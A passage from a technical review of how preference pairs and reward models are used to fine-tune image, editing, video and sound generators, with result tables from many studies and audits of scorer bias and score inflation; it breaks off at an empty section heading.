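| DPO on 851,000 human-labelled pairs | 21.03 | 0.33 | 3.03 | 6.80 | 3.78 | 5.59 |
| Photographs, no filters | 20.88 | 0.22 | 2.99 | 6.91 | 3.94 | 5.59 |
| Photographs, all filters | 21.04 | 0.38 | 3.06 | 7.33 | 3.96 | 5.64 |
| Filtered photographs, warm-up only | 20.87 | – | – | 6.83 | 3.75 | 5.57 |
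| Filtered photographs, damaged pairs only | 20.74 | – | – | 6.11 | 3.93 | 5.52 |
| Winners from Pick-a-Pic | 21.26 | 0.67 | 3.13 | 7.85 | 3.68 | 5.86 |
| Popular AI images from Civitai | 21.57 | 0.74 | 3.22 | 8.67 | 4.01 | 5.96 |

The unfiltered photographs worked about as well as the human-labelled pairs, scoring higher on two measures, the same on one and lower on three. A developer can therefore improve a weak generator without a reward model, because how the pairs are built already determines which image should be preferred. Filtering the photographs with PickScore brought a further, modest gain.

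The damaged pairs contributed less than the method's description suggests. On their own, they improved image quality but barely changed the preference scores, and most of the gain in HPSv3 came from the warm-up. Chen and colleagues also got nearly the same results when they replaced the damaged copies with entirely new Stable Diffusion 1.5 images made from the photographs' captions.

The last two rows suggest that a winner need not be a photograph either. With the same two stages, generated images from Pick-a-Pic beat the filtered photographs on five of six measures, and popular images from Civitai, a site for sharing AI-generated images, beat them on all six. The scorers may score generated images higher because most of them were trained on comparisons between such images. But in all three cases, people had already selected the winners, whether as professional photographs, in direct comparisons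 or by engaging with them online. The method replaces the reward model with human-selected images that are better than the generator's own. Such images are easy to find for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which dates from 2022, but harder to find for a strong current generator. Comparing a photograph with a damaged copy also doesn't show which of two undamaged images people would prefer.

The method did work with the filtered pairs on a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Eighteen people compared images for 15 anime prompts and 15 concept-art prompts. The majority preferred the trained version to the original on 11 of the 15 prompts in each category. They also preferred it to a version trained with DPO on Pick-a-Pic for 9 of the anime prompts and 10 of the concept-art prompts, but with so few prompts, this second result could easily be due to chance.

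### Labels for intermediate steps

Ordinary diffusion DPO applies a finished pair's label at every noise level, but the label can be wrong at some of them. Suppose people choose image A for its beautiful lighting, although the kettle is on the wrong side. At low noise, the lighting is visible, so the label is useful for training. At high noise, little more than the layout is visible, and the same label trains the generator to prefer the wrong layout. If the layout had no influence on people's choices, the label would be nearly random at high noise, which would slow learning without pushing it in a particular direction.

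An experiment by Bhatnagar shows how early the generator can settle an image's layout. It used 33 prompts on which online reinforcement learning had greatly improved Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and split the 40 steps for each image between the original and trained versions. When the trained version ran the first 8 steps and the original ran the rest, 89% of the improvement remained, compared with only 30% when the original ran the first 8. A preference based on details that appear after the first 8 steps contains no information about what the generator should do during those steps.

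Step-by-step preference optimisation (SPO) therefore makes a new comparison at each denoising step. From one partly denoised image, the generator produces several candidates for the next step. A reward model trained on noisy images scores them, and the best and worst form a pair. Generation then continues from a randomly chosen candidate. Because all the candidates share the same history, the label reflects only what changed in that step. Latent preference optimisation (LPO) also compares images at intermediate noise levels, but it scores them using the diffusion model's own features, so it doesn't have to convert them into pixels first.

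Both methods need reliable scores for noisy images, but ordinary reward models such as ImageReward become reliable only late in denoising. The pairs also come from one generator's denoising process, so a developer can't simply reuse them for another generator.

*SAIL* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists automatic scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained with SPO and with ordinary DPO. The SPO version scored higher on aesthetics (5.68 against 5.48) and slightly higher on PickScore (21.20 against 21.07), but lower on ImageReward (0.158 against 0.206). Comparing candidates with a shared history may teach the model more about fine detail than about what should be in the picture. Chen and colleagues likewise describe SPO as a method for improving aesthetics.

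### Making new pairs as the generator changes

A fixed dataset becomes less relevant during training because the generator stops making some of the faults in the losing images and may develop new ones that no pair shows. The problem is worse if an older generator made the images. When Chen and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with DPO on Pick-a-Pic, all four preference scores rose but the DeQA image quality score fell from 4.09 to 3.96. Training on the photographs raised it to 4.26.

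One remedy is to alternate between training and building a new dataset. He and colleagues do this without an external reward model. They first train the generator with DPO on 50,000 human-labelled pairs, about 6% of Pick-a-Pic. In each later round, the generator makes eight images for each of 10,000 or 20,000 new prompts and ranks them itself. The ranking relies on the result from the derivation of DPO that a trained generator implies a reward:

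$$\hat r(x)\approx-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\big(e_\theta(x)-e_{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

The two errors are those in the DPO loss, with a fixed earlier version of the generator as the reference. An image scores high if training has made the generator better at denoising it. He and colleagues average each image's score over ten random draws of noise and noise level. They then pair the highest-scoring image with the lowest and mix in some of the original human-labelled pairs. The current generator becomes the reference model for the next round of DPO.

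| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Human-labelled pairs | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 20.62 | −0.013 | 5.38 | 26.21 |
| DPO on Pick-a-Pic | 851,000 | 21.07 | 0.206 | 5.48 | 26.57 |
| SAIL, before self-labelling | 50,000 | 20.80 | 0.072 | 5.42 | 26.38 |
| SAIL, after one round | 50,000 | 20.89 | 0.114 | 5.46 | 26.49 |
| SAIL, after two rounds | 50,000 | 20.95 | 0.173 | 5.47 | 26.65 |
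| SAIL, after three rounds | 50,000 | 21.00 | 0.233 | 5.49 | 26.75 |

After three rounds, the generator had caught up on most measures with the version trained on the full dataset. Stable Diffusion XL also improved over two rounds, though its PickScore stopped rising after the first. These scores don't separate the effect of fresh images from that of additional training. The self-made labels also contain no new information about people's preferences. They extend what the generator learned from the first 50,000 pairs, including any biases, to other prompts. The theory of repeated selection predicts that such biases will grow, though the human-labelled pairs in the mixture should slow this down.

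Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught*, renew the pairs much more often and use an outside judge. Their system, SearchGen, is for subjects a generator doesn't know, such as the mascot of a recent event. A vision-language model looks up pictures and facts on the web and adds them to the prompt. The generator then trains on these enriched prompts in short cycles:

1. The current generator makes five images for each prompt in a batch of 64.
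2. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scores the images on up to nine criteria, including a checklist written for the prompt.
3. The highest- and lowest-scoring images form a preference pair. A penalty for structural similarity discourages pairs of nearly identical images.
4. The generator takes two training steps with the DPO loss, and the cycle starts again with new images.

The similarity penalty is compatible with OSPO's use of near-identical images, because in OSPO the developer knows what the small difference is. When two ordinary samples are nearly identical, a gap between their scores could easily be noise in the judge.

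SearchGen also differs from standard DPO by replacing the frozen reference model with a moving average of recent versions of the generator. The penalty for diverging from the reference model therefore limits how fast the generator changes more than how far it can eventually move from where it began.

Training used about 7,000 pairs and 192 GPU-hours. FLUX.2 Klein, a four-billion-parameter generator, improved from 26.4 to 29.2 out of 100 on prompts that require outside knowledge but slipped from 54.6 to 54.0 on prompts that don't. BAGEL improved from 23.4 to 24.7 on the knowledge prompts. The web-search model was the same before and after, so the gain came from training the generator. A different vision-language model, Gemini 3 Flash, did the final scoring, which makes it less likely that the generators had just learned the training judge's quirks. But Wang and colleagues did not train a version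 on the same number of pairs from the original generator, so the contribution of freshness is unknown.

### Fixed pairs, online training and best-of-N

Online reinforcement learning uses each image immediately, so it stores no pairs. Croitoru and colleagues compared one such method, DDPO, with DPO, using the same reward models and number of training steps for both. With pairs in random order, DPO scored close to DDPO on most DrawBench measures, as the earlier table shows. On the animal prompts, it scored higher than DDPO on all three measures for the LCM and lower on all three for Stable Diffusion. When DPO trained on easy pairs first, it matched or beat DDPO in every case, though some of its leads were smaller than the variation between runs.

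For the same number of steps, online training takes more compute than DPO because it also has to generate images during training, while DPO can reuse saved ones. Croitoru and colleagues found that training on ordered pairs roughly matched the performance of DPO or DDPO with only about a tenth as many images per prompt. Newer methods such as Flow-GRPO, which compares each image with others from the same prompt, have largely replaced DDPO.

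The difference was much larger in the five-way experiment by Xu, Zeng and Zhao, where online reinforcement learning did far better than DPO. That experiment rewarded correctness, while two of the three scorers used by Croitoru and colleagues measured general appeal.

Bhatnagar's results suggest one reason online training might do better on correctness. He compared best-of-N with a public Flow-GRPO version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and the result depended almost entirely on whether the prompt specified a position, such as one object to the left of another. The table gives the difference in the share of images that people judged correct. Negative numbers mean that the trained generator's single image was correct more often.

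| How the original generator's image was chosen | 319 prompts without a position | 79 prompts with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 16, by a small vision-language model | +2.2 points | −36.7 points |
| Best of 16, by a larger one | +5.6 points | −34.2 points |
| Best of 32, by the automatic judges themselves | +4.1 points | −40.5 points |
| A correct image among 8, if a person could find one | +10.0 points | −40.5 points |

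On position prompts, a person found a correct image among eight from the original generator only 52% of the time, while a single image from the trained generator was correct 92% of the time. A dataset built from those eight images would have no correct winner for nearly half of these prompts, however good the reward model was. An online method can build on rare successes, because once training makes a correct arrangement slightly more likely, the next batch contains more correct images to learn from. Repeated rounds of DPO could in principle do the same, but a single fixed dataset cannot. Bhatnagar did not train any generator on pairs, so this is an inference from his sampling results.

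A dataset builder could also sample more images per prompt. Within 128 attempts per prompt, the trained generator alone solved 20 prompts and the original alone solved 3. With 1,024 attempts, the original solved 10 of the 20 it had missed. But the scorer then has to pick out the rare correct image. Across all prompts, a set of 16 images contained a correct one 75.6% of the time by the automatic judges' standard, while the small vision-language model picked a correct one only 58.8% of the time. In a dataset built this way, about one winner in six would be wrong even though a correct image was available.

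For a developer who only wants better images, the choice between best-of-N and online training also depends on how many prompts the generator will serve. The Flow-GRPO version needed about 2,000 GPU-hours of training, twice as many as in the earlier break-even estimate, so it would break even with best-of-16 after about 267,000 prompts. Bhatnagar estimates that a newer method, which reaches a similar GenEval score in about 90 hours on faster GPUs, would break even after about 36,000.

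Developers can also use fixed pairs after online training. Chen and colleagues applied their photograph method to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after Flow-GRPO training, and all the automatic scores they reported rose further. In their examples, the online training had given images a rather uniform style, and the photograph method made the lighting and colours more natural.

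## Experiments in image editing, video and sound

Most of the experiments so far scored newly generated still images. Developers follow the same steps for edited images, video and sound, but the scorer has more to check. An edit must follow the instruction and leave the rest of the image unchanged. A video must also show plausible motion, and a sound clip must contain the described events, often in a particular order.

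### How well scorers judge each medium

*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 3,725 output pairs covering nine tasks. Annotators wrote criteria for each prompt, then three of them judged which output in a pair better met a criterion. The table shows how often automatic judges agreed with the human label, excluding ties.

| Output | Average of tested models | GPT-4o | PickScore | Omni-RewardModel-BT |
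|---|---|---|---|---|
| New images | 64.6% | 69.6% | 69.6% | 67.1% |
| Edited images | 58.1% | 73.9% | 57.5% | 65.7% |
| Video | 66.6% | 73.2% | 76.0% | 72.8% |
| Sound | 52.6% | 53.3% | – | 66.4% |

PickScore was trained only on still images, yet it predicted people's video preferences better than GPT-4o did. The videos came from early generators, so people may often have judged them by how the frames looked rather than by the motion. PickScore did much worse on image edits, probably because it doesn't take the original image as input.

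The six general models that could process sound did barely better than guessing. The test may understate their ability, because all the sound clips came from one generator, while the new images came from 27. Omni-RewardModel-BT, the team's reward model, reached 66.4% although its preference data contained no sound, so some of what it learned from other media carried over to sound.

### Choosing edits for fine-tuning

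Open datasets for training image editors are large but uneven in quality, because automatic systems produced their edits. In *EditReward*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to pick out the good examples. They collected 9,557 pictures with editing instructions, and six editing models made 12 versions of each. An annotator scored seven of these from 1 to 4, separately for following the instruction and for visual quality. Unrequested changes lowered the instruction score. The seven scored versions of each picture form 21 pairs, which gives about 200,000 pairs in total.

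The reward model is a fine-tuned vision-language model that takes the original picture, the instruction and the edit. Like HPSv3, it outputs a mean and a spread, but it does this separately for each of the two criteria and then averages the means. Some pairs tie overall because one edit follows the instruction better and the other looks better. The team put each of these pairs into the training data twice, with opposite labels. The Bradley–Terry loss on two opposite labels is lowest when the margin is zero, which trains the model to give the two edits equal overall scores.

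On GenAI-Bench's editing pairs, which allow ties as an answer, EditReward was right 65.7% of the time and GPT-5 59.6%. Both did much worse at ranking four edits. On the EditReward team's own test, EditReward got the order right only 11.5% of the time and GPT-5 12.8%.

Wu and colleagues then scored the 46,000 editing examples in ShareGPT-4o-Image, a dataset of GPT-4o-generated images, and fine-tuned the open editor Step1X-Edit on the highest-scoring ones. GPT-4o rated the results from 0 to 10 on GEdit-Bench, which has English and Chinese instructions.

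| Training examples | Following instructions (English) | Visual quality (English) | Overall (English) | Overall (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.13 | 7.00 | 6.44 | 6.98 |
| All 46,000 | 7.35 | 6.89 | 6.78 | 6.58 |
| Top 30,000 | 7.63 | 6.89 | 6.96 | 6.89 |
| Top 20,000 | 7.85 | 6.93 | 7.09 | 7.00 |
| Top 10,000 | 7.69 | 6.87 | 6.94 | 6.99 |

Training on the best 20,000 examples worked better than training on the full dataset in both languages. In English, the editor improved only at following instructions, and its visual quality never rose above its original level. In Chinese, training on the full dataset made the editor worse, and training on the best examples only returned it to its original performance.

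The experiment has no random subset of 20,000 examples, so some of the advantage over the full dataset could come from training on less data. The top 20,000 beat both the top 10,000 and the top 30,000, but the model was trained only once on each subset. The instructions used to train EditReward also included 606 from GEdit-Bench, so it had learned what people liked on the benchmark's tasks, which may have helped it choose examples suited to them.

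### When an unchanged picture scores well

EditReward still sometimes overrated bright, saturated edits and edits that changed the requested object correctly but distorted the background. The second error is specific to editing, because a scorer can detect it only by closely comparing the edited image with the original.

The opposite error is to overrate an edit that changes too little. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) met this error in *Trust Your Critic* when training the editor Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 with online reinforcement learning. Their reward model, FIRM-Edit-8B, separately scores how well an edit carries out the instruction and how well it preserves everything else. When they averaged the two scores, the editor learned to return the original picture almost unchanged. Its overall score on GEdit-Bench fell from 7.54 to 1.06, while its visual quality score rose from 7.86 to 8.71.

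Suppose the instruction is to turn the red kettle blue, and both scores run from 0 to 1. An unchanged picture gets 0 for execution and 1 for preservation, an average of 0.5. A picture with a blue kettle and a damaged cup might get 0.6 and 0.3, an average of 0.45, and lose. Zhao and colleagues replaced the average with

$$R=\text{execution}\times(0.6+0.4\times\text{preservation}).$$

The unchanged picture now gets 0 and the imperfect edit gets 0.43. The editor trained with this formula scored 7.84. Keeping the sum and only raising the weight of execution from 0.5 to 0.6 was not enough, and the editor trained that way scored 6.51.

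The experiment did not involve building a dataset, but the same arithmetic applies to choosing winners for DPO. EditReward's average has a milder version of the problem. On its annotators' scale, an unchanged photograph could get 1 for the instruction and 4 for quality, the same average as an edit with 3 and 2. Taking the lower of the two scores would favour the real edit. Wu and colleagues tried this, but it matched human choices on GenAI-Bench less often than the average did (60.0% against 64.0%). Averaging may therefore be riskier for training, even though it was more accurate in a test of typical edits.

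Preservation is also harder to judge. On a five-point scale, the general model Qwen3-VL-8B's scores differed from human scores by an average of 0.66 points for execution and 1.12 for preservation. To label the training data for the reward model FIRM-Edit-8B, Zhao and colleagues had a large model describe the differences between the original and edited images before scoring them. FIRM-Edit-8B, which was trained from Qwen3-VL-8B, had errors of 0.53 for execution and 0.73 for preservation.

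### Video pairs from a combined score

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *VideoDPO*, built one of the first preference datasets for video without human labels. Their OmniScore combines existing automatic measures of three things:

- the quality and attractiveness of individual frames;
- the consistency of the subject and background, flicker, and the smoothness and amount of motion;
- the match between the video and the prompt.

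For each of 10,000 prompts written by users, the generator being trained made four videos, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed a pair. The team then gave unusual pairs more weight. If $p(s)$ is the share of videos with a score near $s$, the DPO loss for a pair gets the weight

$$w=\left(\frac{b}{\sqrt{p(s_w)\,p(s_l)}}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $b$ is a constant and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the effect. With $\alpha=1$, a pair whose scores occur in 1% and 4% of videos counts five times as much as a pair whose scores each occur in 10%. Wide margins usually involve rare scores, so the rule tends to favour clear differences. But it would also give a high weight to two exceptionally good videos that hardly differ.

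The team evaluated the results with VBench, the collection of automatic video tests that had inspired OmniScore. The generator VideoCrafter2's total score rose from 80.4 to 81.9, but its scores improved on some tests and fell on others.

| VBench test | Original VideoCrafter2 | After VideoDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Several objects | 40.7 | 52.3 |
| Spatial relations | 35.9 | 48.7 |
| Scene | 55.3 | 71.1 |
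| Amount of motion | 42.5 | 32.6 |
| Smoothness of motion | 97.7 | 92.2 |
| Consistency of the subject | 96.9 | 95.7 |

The trained generator followed prompts much better, but its videos had less motion, and the motion was less smooth. As with still images, a combined score can hide this trade-off. It did not appear in T2V-Turbo, another generator, whose motion scores rose slightly. No people judged the videos, and OmniScore resembles VBench, so the total score is weak evidence of what viewers would prefer.

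Liu and colleagues also report that performance improved with stronger weighting and with more videos per prompt. However, their published VBench scores for two and three videos per prompt are identical to those for two of the weighting settings. This suggests a copying error, so neither comparison is reliable.

### Separate scores for appearance, motion and text

For *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), twelve generators made 108,000 videos from 16,000 prompts, and professional annotators compared 182,000 pairs. For each pair, the annotators chose a winner or declared a tie separately for visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt.

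The reward model VideoReward scores a video's visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt. It is a small vision-language model that reads its input in order. The team placed the markers for visual and motion quality after the video but before the prompt, so these two scores cannot depend on the prompt. Otherwise, the same video could get different visual scores with different prompts.

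The model also learns from ties, using an extension of the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\text{A preferred})=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+\theta e^{r_B}},\qquad P(\text{B preferred})=\frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B}+\theta e^{r_A}}.$$

The remaining probability is the chance of a tie. With $\theta$ set to 5, two videos with equal scores tie two thirds of the time, and each wins one sixth of the time. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model often gave tied videos quite different scores, while this version kept their scores close. A dataset builder could use it to leave out pairs that people would call equal.

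VideoReward agreed with human choices on 74.7% of pairs for motion and 75.7% for visual quality. It samples only two frames per second, about ten for a five-second clip, so it can miss a brief flicker between sampled frames. Video reward models can also be less accurate on newer generators, as much as image scorers are. VideoScore, an earlier reward model, was right on 71.7% of pairs from older generators but only 50.2% of pairs from newer ones. The *Step-Video-T2V Technical Report* (2025) describes one remedy, periodically retraining the reward model on new human labels as the generator changes.

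To train a generator, Liu and colleagues relabeled the pairs in their dataset using the average of the three scores. The generator was a flow-matching model, so the DPO loss compares errors in the estimated direction rather than in the noise. An exact conversion of the diffusion loss multiplies these errors by $(1-t)^2$, where $t$ runs from 0 for the finished video to 1 for pure noise. At $t=0.9$ the factor is 0.01, so the penalty for moving away from the reference model nearly vanishes at high noise. The team compared this version with one that omits the factor.

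The table shows how often VideoReward scored each trained version above the original on one set of prompts, and each version's VBench total.

| Training | Visual quality | Motion | Match to prompt | VBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.2 |
| SFT on winners | 61.3% | 76.1% | 46.4% | 82.3 |
| Reward weighting | 59.1% | 69.7% | 48.4% | 82.3 |
| DPO, exact factor | 88.4% | 91.2% | 28.1% | 80.9 |
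| DPO, no factor | 91.0% | 81.0% | 68.3% | 83.4 |

With the exact factor, DPO produced the highest win rate for motion but by far the lowest for matching the prompt. Averaging the three win rates would have ranked this version above SFT and hidden its poor prompt matching. DPO without the factor improved all three scores. The team used VideoReward both to label the pairs and to judge the results, and the gain on VBench was only 0.2 points, but they report that human evaluators also preferred the version without the factor to the original. Training for too long still damaged the videos, so the team used LoRA rather than updating the whole generator.

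### Comparing candidates before scoring them

A reward model may pick one output in a direct comparison but give the other a higher individual score. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* uses both comparisons and scores to build pairs. For each prompt, its reward model, UnifiedReward, compares ten candidates in five pairs. The highest-scoring winner and the lowest-scoring loser form the final preference pair.

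The comparisons change which two candidates this procedure selects only when they contradict the scores, for example by removing a top-scoring image that loses to its partner. If the comparisons and scores always agreed, the highest-scoring candidate would win its comparison and the lowest-scoring one would lose, so the procedure would select the same two candidates as the scores alone.

An experiment on Stable Diffusion XL compared ways of choosing the preference pairs, with the same amount of DPO training for each. The PickScore values are on a different scale from those in earlier tables.

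| Pairs | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 57.8 | 32.6 | 0.84 |
| Random | 58.3 | 31.5 | 0.75 |
| Individual scores only | 60.9 | 32.6 | 0.94 |
| Comparisons only | 62.9 | 33.1 | 1.01 |
| Both | 68.3 | 34.5 | 1.09 |

Training on random pairs lowered two of the three scores, so the improvement came from the selection and not just from more training. The earlier inpainting experiments also found no benefit from random pairs. Using both UnifiedReward's comparisons and its scores worked better than using either alone, which suggests that their errors partly differ. However, all three measures in the table are reward models, and no people judged the images.

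For video, the team trained T2V-Turbo on 10,000 pairs. Its VBench total rose from 80.95 to 82.10, compared with 81.80 for VideoDPO, which took its prompts from the same source. The two methods are not fully independent, because UnifiedReward learned to compare videos by training on VideoDPO's machine-labelled pairs. It also learned from human scores of individual videos and from judgements of images. Adding image data improved its accuracy on a test of newer videos. A version trained only on generated video was right 62.4% of the time, compared with 70.7% for one also trained on generated images and 79.3% for the full model.

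A later version, described in *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), reasons at length before giving a judgment. According to the survey *Video Generation Models* (2026), newer preference methods for video also compare clips in more detail than a single label per clip allows. One of them, PhysHPO, selects high-quality real videos as training examples of plausible motion.

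### Repeated selection for sound

When Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2024) trained a sound-effects generator in *TangoFlux*, text-to-audio generation had few preference datasets and no standard reward model. They used CLAP as the reward model, an audio counterpart of CLIP that measures how similar a sound clip is to a written description. CLAP was trained on recordings and captions, not on human preferences, so its score doesn't directly measure which of two fitting clips people would rather hear. It also gives one score for the whole clip, so if the prompt asks for a dog barking and then a door slamming, a clip with the sounds in reverse order may score almost as well.

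Training took five rounds:

1. The team drew 20,000 prompts from a pool of 45,000, and the current generator made five clips for each.
2. CLAP scored the clips, and the best and worst for each prompt formed a pair.
3. The generator trained on these pairs, and the next round began with the new version.

The loss was the DPO loss plus the ordinary training loss on the winner. The second term was meant to prevent likelihood displacement but only slowed it. The errors on winners and losers rose in every round, with or without the second term, even while the generator's test results improved.

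The next table compares the full procedure with a single round on each of three datasets. BATON contains human judgements of whether a clip matches its prompt, and Audio-Alpaca is an older preference dataset. The first column shows distance from real recordings, and lower is better.

| Training | Distance from real recordings | CLAP score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2 | 0.431 |
| BATON, one round | 80.5 | 0.437 |
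| Audio-Alpaca, one round | 80.0 | 0.448 |
| CLAP-ranked pairs, one round | 79.1 | 0.453 |
| CLAP-ranked pairs, five rounds | 75.1 | 0.480 |

The differences after one round are small, and the CLAP score favours pairs ranked by CLAP, although the team used a different version of CLAP for testing. The distance from real recordings, which does not depend on CLAP, also improved. In a listening test with 50 prompts, people ranked TangoFlux above three other generators for both sound quality and relevance. They did not hear the model before preference training, so the test doesn't measure how much the pairs contributed.

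When Hung and colleagues repeated the training with the same pairs in every round, the CLAP score peaked in the second round, and by the fifth it was lower than after the first. With new pairs in each round, it kept rising until the fourth. This comparison tests the effect of fresh data more directly than the image studies in the previous section, because both versions had the same number of rounds. But the new pairs also brought new prompts, so the benefit may come partly from the greater variety of prompts.

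### Sizes, costs and lessons from still images

| Scorer | What it learned from | Outputs scored | Training set | Change in test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EditReward | About 200,000 human-labelled pairs | 46,000 edits | 20,000 examples | GEdit-Bench: 6.78 (full dataset) to 7.09 |
| OmniScore | No new preference data | 40,000 videos | 10,000 pairs | VBench: 80.4 to 81.9 |
| UnifiedReward, for video | 236,000 examples from several tasks | 100,000 videos | 10,000 pairs | VBench: 81.0 to 82.1 |
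| CLAP | Captioned recordings | 500,000 clips | 100,000 pairs over five rounds | CLAP score: 0.431 to 0.480 |

Selecting from an existing dataset takes the least compute of these approaches. EditReward scored all 46,000 edits in under three GPU-hours. TangoFlux takes 3.7 seconds to make a 30-second clip, so generating the 100,000 clips for one round would take about 100 GPU-hours. Choosing how many candidates to generate is harder for video. For T2V-Turbo, UnifiedReward needed two and a half times as many videos as VideoDPO, and its VBench total was 0.3 points higher.

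Fine-tuning on winners alone was as unreliable for video as for images. It lowered VideoCrafter2's VBench total from 80.4 to 78.8 but slightly raised CogVideo's. The better result in editing fits the earlier evidence that the source of the images matters. Step1X-Edit learned from edits by GPT-4o, a stronger system, while the two video generators learned from their own outputs.

The advice to keep only pairs with a wide margin transferred less well to video. When VideoDPO removed the quarter of pairs with the smallest differences, VideoCrafter2's total score fell from 81.9 to 81.4, and removing three quarters lowered it to 80.1. FiFA had got good results with 5,000 pairs, but it chose them from 850,000 and deliberately kept the prompts varied. VideoDPO had only one pair per prompt, so removing a pair also removed its prompt.

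## Audits of bias, score inflation and lost variety

If a developer uses the same reward model to choose the training images and to measure the result, a bias in that model can look like an improvement. Suppose the model adds 0.5 to the score of any image with saturated colours. The generator makes such images half the time, and the four candidates for each prompt are otherwise equally good. The top candidate is then muted only if all four are, which happens for 1 prompt in 16. A generator that perfectly learned an SFT set of these top candidates would make saturated images 94% of the time. Its average score would rise by 0.22, although nothing else about its images had changed. If each DPO pair used the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates, 14 of every 16 pairs would have a saturated winner and a muted loser.

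In this example, a second scorer would reveal the inflated score only if it did not share the first scorer's bias. Some of the gain may be real, because people may like stronger colours up to a point. Reward over-optimisation begins when the score keeps rising but people no longer like the images any better, so confirming it requires human judgements as well as scores.

### One generator scored by five models

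In *Drifting Preference Optimization for One-Step Generative Models*, Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026) trained the one-step generator SD-Turbo towards different scorers, then measured each version with five of them. During training, the current generator made 24 images for a prompt, and the scorer picked the winner in each of 12 random pairs. The update moved the generator's output towards the features of the winners and away from those of the losers. Although this is online training, the scorer only ranks images, as it does when a developer builds preference pairs.

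| Trained towards | PickScore | CLIP | Aesthetic | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 21.88 | 26.47 | 6.05 | 5.75 | 35.80 |
| PickScore | 23.40 | 26.28 | 6.39 | 10.09 | 35.24 |
| CLIP | 21.04 | 28.62 | 5.49 | 3.31 | 36.82 |
| HPSv2 | 21.13 | 27.82 | 5.40 | 5.60 | 39.42 |
| ImageReward | 21.54 | 23.98 | 6.31 | 16.25 | 32.56 |
| CLIP and PickScore | 23.01 | 28.60 | 6.33 | 10.08 | 37.36 |
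| Aesthetic and PickScore | 22.78 | 23.61 | 7.43 | 8.51 | 31.38 |
| CLIP, aesthetic and PickScore | 22.94 | 27.18 | 7.06 | 10.70 | 35.08 |

Training on ImageReward nearly tripled the ImageReward score, from 5.75 to 16.25, but lowered HPSv2 by 3.24 and CLIP by 2.49. These drops are large compared with the gains from training directly on those scores, which were 3.62 for HPSv2 and 2.15 for CLIP.

The disagreement proves that the ImageReward gain did not extend to every measure. It does not prove that the images got worse, because HPSv2 and CLIP could be wrong, and nobody asked people which version they preferred. HPSv2 and CLIP are also not independent measures. HPSv2 is a fine-tuned version of CLIP, and the two scores moved in the same direction in six of the seven training runs.

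Combining scorers helped only when one of them measured what the others missed. CLIP and PickScore together raised all five scores. PickScore and the aesthetic predictor together lowered the CLIP and HPSv2 scores further than ImageReward had. Adding CLIP to that pair raised the CLIP score above its starting point, but the HPSv2 score stayed slightly below its own.

A held-out scorer, one not used in training, can also miss a fault. Jiang and colleagues used PickScore to train both their own method and DRaFT, which back-propagates through the reward model. On SDXL-Turbo, DRaFT scored higher on both PickScore (24.45 against 23.66) and the held-out ImageReward (12.70 against 12.46). Yet Jiang and colleagues found visible artefacts in DRaFT's images, and the vision-language model Qwen3-VL chose their own method's images more often. Qwen3-VL was instructed to penalise deformed bodies and not to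 choose an image merely for being glossy or saturated, while ImageReward had no such instructions. The comparison again included no human raters.

In the inpainting experiments described earlier, other reward models also missed a decline that appeared in GPT-4's ratings. The decline did not appear when an ensemble supplied the labels. These experiments are closer to dataset building because they used fixed preference pairs, but they too rely on a machine judge.

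### Polished images that ignore the prompt

Several scorers give higher scores to images with a particular look, such as the saturated colours and dense detail seen in earlier experiments. This bias does the most harm when a user asks for a different look.

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested this with 300 image captions in *Position*, a paper arguing against a single aesthetic standard for generators. A vision-language model rewrote each caption to request effects that people usually dislike, such as poor lighting or a bleak mood. Ten generators made one image from the original caption and one from the rewrite. A large vision-language model, which agreed well with human raters, then judged which image better fitted the rewritten caption. The table shows how often each scorer, given the rewritten caption, chose the same image as this judge.

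| Scorer | Chose the better-fitting image |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

BLIP and CLIP, which have no preference training, did best, so the prompts were not too hard for small models to follow. HPSv3 did worse than guessing, although it beats PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward on every test of ordinary human choices in the earlier accuracy table. HPSv3 was also usually wrong when the prompt asked for a negative emotion and the alternative was the same scene with a happy face. It chose the angry face 19% of the time and the sad face 44%, while BLIP chose them 96% and 95% of the time.

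Training HPSv3 on over a million new human choices did not prevent this. Guo and colleagues argue that its data selection made the problem worse, because the qualifying test for annotators and the agreement threshold for pairs both filter out unusual tastes.

Guo and colleagues also examined generators after online reinforcement learning. In one version of FLUX.1-dev, training with CLIP as a second scorer alongside HPSv2.1 did not protect prompt-following. For about 64% of the rewritten prompts, the model's image showed the requested effects no better than its image for the ordinary caption. In a separate test of facial expressions, it scored 0.27 for anger, compared with 0.51 for the original FLUX.1-dev, but 0.61 for happiness, compared with 0.50 for the original.

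Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium allows a better comparison because the team had two versions trained with the same method but different rewards. On the rewritten prompts, the original generator's images averaged 6.5 for conventional quality on HPSv3, compared with 10.7 for the version trained on PickScore and 6.6 for the version trained on GenEval's checks of objects, counts and positions. The shift towards conventional images therefore probably came from the reward rather than from online training itself. However, the PickScore version's rate of following the rewritten prompts was not significantly lower than the original's.

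### Attractive faces and the people who judge them

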